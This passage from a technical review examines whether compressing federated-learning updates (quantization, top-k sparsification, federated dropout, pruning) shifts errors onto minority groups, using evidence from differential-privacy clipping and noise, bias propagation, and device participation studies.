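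Even with results by group, the experiment would differ from the 2020 one in model size and task. Its network takes up 114 kilobytes, or fewer than 30,000 weights, while the ResNet-18 used in 2020 has about 11 million. The experiment's task is detecting smiles, and smiling is much less closely tied to sex than blond hair, the 2020 label. A finding of no harm would therefore be weak evidence about tasks where label and group are strongly linked.

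Compressing every update in the same way also changes who bears the errors. Ordinary random sparsification favours changes that many clients share, because each client drops different entries. With secure aggregation, all clients drop the same entries in a given round, so the server receives changes to a given weight from every client or from none. Averaging over more clients then no longer helps common patterns. Rare patterns are still transmitted poorly, but no longer worse than common ones.

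Product quantization might have the opposite effect. Prasad and colleagues have the server build one codebook for all clients from public data or earlier combined updates, both of which are likely to reflect the majority. In an invented example, a codebook for blocks of two weights has the patterns (0.5, 0.1), (−0.5, −0.1) and (0, 0). A typical client's block of (0.45, 0.12) becomes (0.5, 0.1). An unusual client's block of (0.1, 0.5) is nearest to (0, 0), so the client reports no change for those weights. Random errors would cancel over many rounds, but this one recurs until the server changes the codebook. Product quantization best preserved average accuracy at high compression, but it could plausibly harm unusual clients in this way. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server can't tell which clients' updates the codebook fits badly.

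### Total distortion and small updates

Mitchell, Charles and colleagues (2022) ran a broader comparison of compression methods in *Optimizing the Communication-Accuracy Trade-off in Federated Learning with Rate-Distortion Theory*. They used four tasks, including predicting the next word in posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a programming Q&A website. Each run had 1,500 rounds of 50 clients, so at most 75,000 of those users could take part. They judged each method by overall accuracy, bits sent and total distortion, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original and compressed updates over all clients and rounds. Lower total distortion went with higher accuracy on every task.

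Mitchell and colleagues' method uses stochastic rounding with the same step between levels for every client. A popular alternative, QSGD, first scales each client's update by its overall size, so clients with small updates get finer steps. They found that this scaling gave more distortion for the same number of bits, particularly on tasks where clients differed a lot. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-100, where every client had the same number of images. QSGD also gave a visibly worse trade-off between accuracy and upload size on the Stack Overflow tasks, and they suggest the scaling may be the reason.

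A common step is efficient in total but adds proportionally more noise to small updates. In this method, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples before rounding, so clients with little data tend to send small numbers. Suppose that two clients make the same change to a weight, one with 1,000 examples and the other with 10, and that the step is 1:

| | Client with 1,000 examples | Client with 10 examples |
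|---|---|---|
| True entry after weighting | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| What the client sends | 2 or 3, equally often | 0 in 97.5% of cases, 1 in 2.5% |
| Typical error | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Typical error relative to the true entry | 20% | 620% |
| Contribution to total distortion | 0.25 | 0.024 |

After compression, the small client's entry is almost unrecognizable in any one round, but it adds only a tenth as much to total distortion as the large client's entry. Someone choosing a method by total distortion would therefore have little reason to protect the small client. With QSGD's scaling, both clients would have about the same relative error if their updates differed only in size.

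This matters for fairness if a group's data is mostly on clients with few examples, such as the devices of people who rarely use an app. Even then it might not matter much, because stochastic rounding is statistically unbiased and the errors of many small clients partly cancel. Mitchell and colleagues could have checked this by reporting final accuracy separately for test users with many posts and those with few. The Stack Overflow data has no demographic labels in their setup, so comparing groups would require another dataset.

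Mitchell and colleagues also found that rounding coarsely early in training and more finely later saved bits. In the next-word task, they reduced the rounding step from 10 to 0.1 and still reached top accuracy. This seems to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that heavy early compression did lasting damage, but Agarwal's group used low-rank updates, not unbiased rounding. A schedule that suits average accuracy could still reduce accuracy on rare patterns, or it could improve it if the model learns those patterns late, when the rounding is finest.

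### Uneven data and sharper solutions

Other researchers have varied how the data is divided among clients, which is where harm to a minority seems most likely. In *Robust and Communication-Efficient Federated Learning from Non-IID Data*, Sattler, Wiedemann and colleagues (2019) compared compression methods on four learning tasks and varied the number of classes each client held, the share of clients taking part and how unevenly the examples were divided.

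They again measured final accuracy on the whole task. Accuracy by class would have been a useful substitute for accuracy by group, because a class found in only a few clients' data is in much the same position as a small group of people.

*Gradient Compression May Hurt Generalization* (2026) examines a different problem, in which compressed updates produce a model that does worse on new data. It considers stochastic quantization and top-k sparsification, and proposes a form of sharpness-aware minimization as a remedy. This technique looks for weights where the loss has low curvature, so that small changes to the weights barely raise it.

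In Tran and colleagues' analysis, pruning a finished model can do more damage to a group whose loss curves sharply. If compressed updates do lead to solutions with higher curvature, a federated model trained with them might have a normal gap between groups at full precision, then a wider one than usual after engineers prune it for use on phones. This is a guess. To test it, a researcher would have to prune two federated models, one trained with compressed updates and one without, and compare the changes in each group's error rate.

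### Smaller models during training

Some methods shrink the shared model itself during training. They fall between compressing updates and compressing a finished model, and the risk to groups depends on the form of the final model.

The mildest form of model compression in federated learning compresses the copy that the server sends to clients. Caldas and colleagues found that this needs more care than compressing uploads. Accuracy fell unacceptably when they kept half the entries of the downloaded model at 8 bits each, whereas Konečný and colleagues had trained successfully on CIFAR-10 with only a quarter of the entries in each update at the same precision. Rounding the downloaded model to 4 bits without dropping entries did no harm. Caldas and colleagues argued that downloads are more sensitive because errors in a downloaded model do not average out as errors in uploads do.

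Their other method, Federated Dropout, gives each client a smaller version of the model to train. The server removes a random share of the units in each layer, sends the rest, and later adds the client's update to the matching part of the full model. If the server keeps 75% of the units in two neighbouring layers, it keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of the weights between them. Combined with moderate compression, which sends half the update's entries at 4 bits each, this cut uploads 28-fold on two datasets of handwritten characters without reducing accuracy. The compression accounts for a factor of 16, and the smaller model for the rest. Removing more units tended to slow training.

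One of those datasets, EMNIST, was already divided by writer, with 3,550 writers in all. Caldas and colleagues had an average of 45 test characters per writer, enough to compare the same writers with and without compression, but they reported only the average across all writers. They divided the other two datasets randomly among 100 clients, so those experiments had no unusual clients.

The final model in Federated Dropout is full-sized, so it has room for rare examples. A group could still have less influence on it if the group's devices always received smaller versions, as Caldas and colleagues' proposal for adaptive compression would allow. In each round it joined, a device that kept half the units in each layer would help train 25% of the weights between two layers, compared with 56% for a device that kept three-quarters. Because the server chooses the units at random each time, the weaker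 devices would eventually help train every weight. If the server always gave them the same small part of the network, their data would never be used to train the remaining weights.

A chapter of Horváth's thesis is about making federated learning both fair and accurate when clients differ. In that line of work, fairness mainly means including devices with less computing power, which is again different from equal error rates between groups of people.

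Permanent pruning is closest to the 2020 experiment. Hooker and colleagues also pruned during training, so their results are more relevant to federated pruning than to compressed updates. Prasad and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Jiang and colleagues that adjusts the model's size during federated training to reduce communication and computation. If training ends with a sparse model, that model has the same capacity limits as one pruned centrally. Federated pruning adds a risk because the server must choose which weights to remove using information from whichever clients took part.

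### What the surveys cover

Surveys of the two fields suggest why a direct test is hard to find. For *Quantization in Federated Learning*, Ikram, Thakur and colleagues (2026) searched for studies published from 2019 to 2026 and classified about 60 methods. They list seven gaps in the research: benchmarks, theory, deployment outside simulations, quantization tailored to each client, balancing several objectives, privacy, and hardware. None of the seven gaps involves demographic groups. The survey discusses fairness only between clients, for example in keeping participation balanced or accommodating less powerful devices.

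Their proposals for better benchmarks would not fill the gap alone. They recommend reporting bits per update, compression ratio and energy use, but a method could do well on all three while its errors shifted towards one group. They also call for quantization that gives each client its own number of bits, which is close to what Caldas and colleagues had in mind. If the number of bits depends on bandwidth, and bandwidth depends on income, such a method would by design give poorer people noisier updates.

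Research on group fairness has paid little attention to compression. Salazar and colleagues found 48 works on group fairness in federated learning up to March 2025. The four wider concerns they discuss in this literature are differences between clients' data, privacy, robustness to attack, and changes in the data over time. In their advice on benchmarking, they warn that clients with fewer resources may belong to particular groups and may send lower-quality updates. Compression could lower the quality of those updates, but they do not single it out. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), a critical review, traces bias to other choices, including which clients a server selects and how it weights their updates.

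There is therefore very little direct evidence. Caldas, Sattler, Mitchell, Prasad and their colleagues all compressed federated updates and measured overall accuracy. The wireless study measured differences between clients, but it did not isolate compression. None of the five reports error rates by demographic group. A suitable test could still exist outside the areas these surveys cover. Ikram and colleagues concentrate on quantization, so they could miss a study of top-k sparsification that reports accuracy by class, or a study of language models that clients fine-tune with low-rank updates.

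Both fields have used the CelebA dataset, which appears in the work of Prasad and colleagues and in eight of the 48 fairness works. The most popular dataset in the fairness works was the Adult income data, used in 33. According to Salazar and colleagues, no work on federated learning had yet addressed intersectional groups, so these studies could miss harm concentrated in one such group, as it was among older men in the 2020 experiment.

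## Evidence from clipped, noisy and missing updates

Compression is one of several things that can distort an update before it changes the shared model. Private training clips updates and adds noise to them, and slow phones often fail to deliver theirs. Researchers have measured how private training affects different groups far more often than they have measured the effect of compressed updates. Their results apply to compression only to the extent that the distortions are similar.

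### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a trained model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one example. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr(D produces a model in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(D′ produces a model in S) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The standard method changes each training step in two ways:

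1. Clipping: it calculates the gradient gᵢ of each example separately and multiplies it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). A gradient longer than the limit C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
2. Noise: it adds up the clipped gradients, then adds a random number to every entry. The typical size of these numbers is proportional to C.

Clipping limits how much any one example can contribute, and the noise hides that contribution. The federated version clips each client's whole update instead, which protects all of that client's data.

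Clipping preserves each gradient's direction but can change the direction of the average. Suppose nine examples have the gradient (1, 0) and one has (0, 9). The average is (0.9, 0.9). Clipping each gradient to a maximum norm of 1 changes the average to (0.9, 0.1), so the second weight moves only a ninth as far as it would without clipping.

### Rare digits and Reddit users

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a classifier on MNIST digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%, and so did noise alone. Together they lowered it to 77%, well below the 89% that adding the two losses would give. Accuracy on 2s fell only to 98%.

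The likely reason is that a rare class needs large gradients to influence the model despite the noise, and clipping shrinks them. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. With both clipping and noise, the average gradient for 8s had a length of 170 at first and was still 110 after 60 passes through the data, while the clipping limit was 1. For the common digits, it fell from 23 to 11.

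The same thing happened with groups of people. A gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces when training was private. A sentiment classifier lost more accuracy on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 examples. But rarity was not the only factor. Reptiles were fairly rare in a collection of wildlife photographs, yet the private model classified them well.

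Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also ran a federated experiment, which is closer to the question of compressed updates. They trained a next-word model on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users per round, and clipped the updates and added noise. The resulting private models needed two to three times as much training to reach about the same accuracy as the ordinary model (just over 18%). Compared with the ordinary model, they did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about equally well for users with larger vocabularies, and much better for users with very small ones.

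That last result is partly an artefact. Users with tiny vocabularies mostly posted emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single marker for unknown words that a model can easily learn to predict. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's summary, that the experiment shows disproportionate harm to users with bigger vocabularies, is accurate only for the middle of the range. The noise was also weak, at about 1% of the clipping limit compared with 80% in the MNIST experiment, so stronger privacy could give a different pattern. Even so, the experiment shows that distorted updates can shift errors between clients without changing average accuracy.

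### Is the harm from clipping or from noise?

Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, trace most of the disparity to the change in direction. They trained two models on MNIST without noise, again with few 8s. The first took steps in the ordinary direction but with the clipped length, and reached 93.5% accuracy on 8s and 99.0% on 2s. The second took steps in the clipped direction but with the ordinary length, and reached 84.1% on 8s and 96.8% on 2s.

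This comparison doesn't include an undistorted model. The ordinary model in the main experiments reached only 84.3% on 8s, so the settings were presumably different. The result therefore supports a ranking of the two errors but not an estimate of how much each one reduced accuracy.

Their remedy is to shrink all gradients by the same factor, so that few exceed the limit and the average keeps its direction. The table shows accuracy in the main experiments. In the CelebA task, the model predicted a person's sex, and the groups were people with and without glasses.

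| Test images | Ordinary training | Private training | Private, with common scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2s | 98.0% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| MNIST, 8s | 84.3% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| CelebA, without glasses | 95.8% | 86.5% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, with glasses | 89.7% | 74.0% | 84.5% |

Private training widened the gap by 49.0 points on MNIST and 6.4 on CelebA. Common scaling removed about three-quarters of the added gap on MNIST but less than half on CelebA, so something else probably contributes.

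Noise is one candidate. Esipova and colleagues argue that it matters less because it has no systematic direction and tends to cancel out over training. This is true of the weights, but not of the loss. They quote a formula in which noise adds

½ η² C² σ² Tr(Hₐ)

to the loss of group a in one step. Here η is the learning rate, σ the noise level relative to C, and Tr(Hₐ) the total curvature of the group's loss. Suppose that noise leaves a weight 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, equally often. The weight is right on average, but near a minimum the loss rises either way. It rises by 0.01 for a group whose loss has a curvature of 2 and by 0.05 for one with a curvature of 10.

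Xu and Chen (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*. For a small image classifier, they prove a lower bound on each group's expected loss that includes a term proportional to σ²/(γ‖u‖²). Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, γ is the group's share of the training data, and ‖u‖ is the strength of the features that identify its examples. If one group has a quarter as much data as another and features half as strong, its term is 16 times as large. In their simulations, the gaps between groups widened as the noise increased. However, the rarest group also had the weakest features, and the training included clipping, so the simulations don't isolate the effect of rarity or of noise.

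### Later tests of private training

The effect is real but less uniform than the early results suggested. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested six datasets and found that private training significantly widened the accuracy gap in four of them. Whether a gap widened also depended on the measure used, as it does for compression. On the Adult income data, the accuracy gap widened, but the gap in how well the model ranked high earners above low earners did not. On a set of employment records, only the ranking gap widened.

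De Oliveira and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the harm mostly comes from reusing settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers chose for ordinary training. Demelius and colleagues tested this by choosing new settings for private training, which improved overall accuracy on every dataset. But the accuracy gap had widened on four datasets, and it returned to the level of ordinary training on only one of them. Common scaling significantly narrowed the gap on only two of the six datasets, and the pair was not the same before and after they adjusted the settings.

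In *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025) describe how methods that adjust the clipping limit during training, including common scaling, can fail. As the model learns the majority's examples, their gradients shrink, the limit falls too, and the longer gradients from everyone else's examples lose influence.

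They illustrate this with a model that estimates the average of a set of numbers, 60% of them 0 and 40% of them 1. At the true average of 0.4, each 0 pulls the estimate down with a force of 0.4 and each 1 pulls it up with a force of 0.6. The pulls balance, because 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6. If the clipping limit is below 0.4, every number pulls equally hard, and the estimate drifts toward 0 because there are more zeros than ones.

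Setting a minimum for the clipping limit raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 points on two image datasets, compared with adjusting the limit freely. In one of these, Fashion MNIST, the classes that suffered were hard to tell apart, like shirts and coats. They were not rare, since the dataset has equal numbers of each type of clothing.

### How far this carries over to compression

The table compares the errors if clients send similar updates in every round and nobody stores what compression drops.

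| Distortion | Effect on a long update | Error in the average over many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Shortens it to the limit | Systematic, against clients with long updates |
| Privacy noise | Adds noise of a fixed size | Close to zero |
| Top-k sparsification | Keeps its largest entries in full | Systematic, against small entries |
| Unbiased quantization | Adds noise that usually grows with the update | Close to zero |
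| Sign-only | Makes every entry the same size | Systematic, against clients who are outvoted |

Top-k and clipping both change the direction of the average, but they can harm different clients. In the earlier ten-client example, the minority client's update was (0.2, 0.8), which has a length of 0.82. Clipping to a maximum length of 1 would not change it, while keeping only the largest entry of each update reduced that client's progress by 24%. If the update were ten times as long, (2, 8), clipping would cut it to (0.24, 0.97), about an eighth of its length, while top-k would send (0, 8) and lose very little.

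Groups that a model fits poorly tend to have long gradients, as the 8s did, so results on clipping probably overstate the harm that top-k would do to them. Top-k is more dangerous for a group that needs many small changes. Sign-only compression resembles clipping most closely. In Zhao and colleagues' example, training becomes a majority vote as the clipping limit approaches zero, and Chen and colleagues proved the same about sign-only updates.

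The results on noise are more directly relevant to unbiased quantization, because random errors in the weights, whatever their source, raise a group's loss more when that loss curves sharply. Privacy noise is more harmful than compression error because it stays the same size when updates shrink late in training, whereas errors from random sparsification shrink with the updates.

In private training, clipping and noise each lowered accuracy on the 8s by about 4 points, but together they lowered it by 20. Engineers often apply top-k and quantization to the same update, so testing them only separately could miss a similar interaction.

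### Bias that spreads through a few weights

Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, studied whether one client's unfairness spreads to the others through ordinary, uncompressed updates. They used US census records, with the 50 states and Puerto Rico as 51 clients, and every client joined every round. Their main measure was the equalized-odds gap, which is zero when groups have equal error rates.

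For predicting income, the average gap between the sexes was 0.146 when each client trained alone, 0.177 when clients pooled their data and 0.198 with federated learning. The difference between the last two is uncertain because results with pooled data had a standard deviation of 0.030 across runs. Federated learning also gave a wider gap than pooled data for income by race and for predicting age on CelebA. In four other tests, on health coverage and employment, its gap was the same as with pooled data or slightly narrower.

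The evidence that bias spreads between clients is stronger than the evidence that federated learning adds to it. Clients whose own models were the most unfair generally got a fairer model by joining, while those whose own models were fairer got a less fair one. Chang and Shokri then removed one client's update at a time from the average and found that the most biased clients' updates kept widening other clients' gaps throughout training.

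Much of the effect passed through 104 of the network's 1,792 weights, the ones that multiply the input for sex. Biased clients made these weights larger. Dividing them by 10 in the finished model cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.05, and accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96 and lowered accuracy to 67%.

This experiment did not include compressed updates, so we can only infer the effect of sparsification. Suppose one biased client would increase one of these weights by 0.9 and ten others would each decrease it by 0.1. The total is −0.1, so the weight should shrink slightly. If clients use top-k, the biased client will probably send its 0.9, while the others may all drop their −0.1. The total is then +0.9, and the model relies more on sex. Error feedback would eventually deliver the missing decreases.

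The opposite could also happen. If a biased client pushes these weights up by a small amount every round, top-k might drop those changes and slow the spread. Random sparsification would favour neither side on average. Rerunning the experiment with top-k could test this, by comparing the share of sent entries that belong to the 104 weights with the 5.8% expected from a random choice.

Pruning the finished model would narrow the gap only if these weights were among the smallest. If training has made them large, pruning would keep them and remove weights that use other information. However, the experiment is a special case because sex was an explicit input. A network that takes photographs as input has no single set of weights for detecting a person's sex.

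### Who manages to take part

Compression could also reduce under-representation, as Caldas and colleagues suggested, if people with slow connections would otherwise be left out of training. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz and colleagues, describes how slow phones can be left out. If a server needs M updates and a share d of phones is expected to drop out, it invites M/(1 − d) phones. For 1,000 updates and a dropout rate of 20%, it invites 1,250. If it closes the round when the first 1,000 updates arrive, it leaves out the slowest phones, including those that are slow because they have a lot of data to process. Kairouz and colleagues suggest measuring how often each device contributes, since in an unbiased system the expected rate would be the same for all.

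Smaller uploads help when there is a fixed deadline. At 0.1 megabytes per second, a phone takes 67 seconds to send the 6.7-megabyte update from McMahan and colleagues' image model, and 17 seconds to send an 8-bit version. If the deadline allows 30 seconds for uploading, the phone's update can be included only if it is compressed.

The benefit is less certain when the server takes the first updates to arrive. Suppose an old phone trains for 20 seconds and uploads for 10, while a newer phone on a slow connection trains for 5 and uploads for 40. Compressing the updates fourfold cuts the totals from 30 and 45 seconds to 22.5 and 15. The newer phone now finishes first, and the server may leave out the old phone's update. Old phones need less computation, which Caldas and colleagues' smaller training models would provide.

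Missing updates can do more harm than noisy ones because the error they cause repeats in every round. In a round of 1,000 phones, 200 might belong to a group with slow connections. If only 50 of those 200 finish on time, along with all the other phones, the group supplies 5.9% of the updates instead of 20%, and more rounds will not correct this. If each phone instead sends a random sixteenth of its update's entries and 160 of the 200 finish, the group's share rises to 16.7%. A change that only this group's phones make then has a typical error of 31% in one round, but averaging over 100 similar rounds reduces the error to about 3%. With top-k, the error might not average out.

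The most relevant measurements come from *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues, 2026), which studied the movements of 53,253 phones in a European capital and sorted them into three tiers by age, price and speed. The lowest tier made up 22% of phones in the capital and 41% in an earlier nationwide count. These phones were somewhat more common in deprived neighbourhoods, and their owners moved less.

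The researchers then simulated federated training of a model that predicts where a person will go next. They measured unfairness as the share of variation in prediction error explained by the phone's tier. Spreading the tiers evenly across the clients improved fairness by up to 34% without reducing accuracy. FedProx, a training method that keeps each client's model close to the shared one and needs no information about devices, improved it by 21%. The simulation shows that the way phones are distributed among clients affects fairness. But it had three large clients, each holding data from many phones, and did not involve compression, so it does not show that compression would bring missing phones back into training. The researchers also cite evidence from recommendation systems that excluding low-tier devices can make a model significantly less fair.

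Bringing these clients back may not be enough either. Zanella and colleagues found that low-tier phones recorded about a third fewer location points, so they carry less weight in an average weighted by number of examples. *HeteroSwitch* (2024), a study of differences between devices, found that the shared model favoured the dominant types of phone and that higher participation did not always mean high accuracy. *FedSS* (2022), a client-selection proposal, objects that reducing the work or data required of slow clients still treats them differently from other clients.

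A company could easily overlook both the problem and any improvement. Kairouz and colleagues point out that engineers usually evaluate a federated model on the platform that trained it. Phones too slow to send an update may also fail to send back test results, so the recorded error rate would leave out many of the people the model serves worst.
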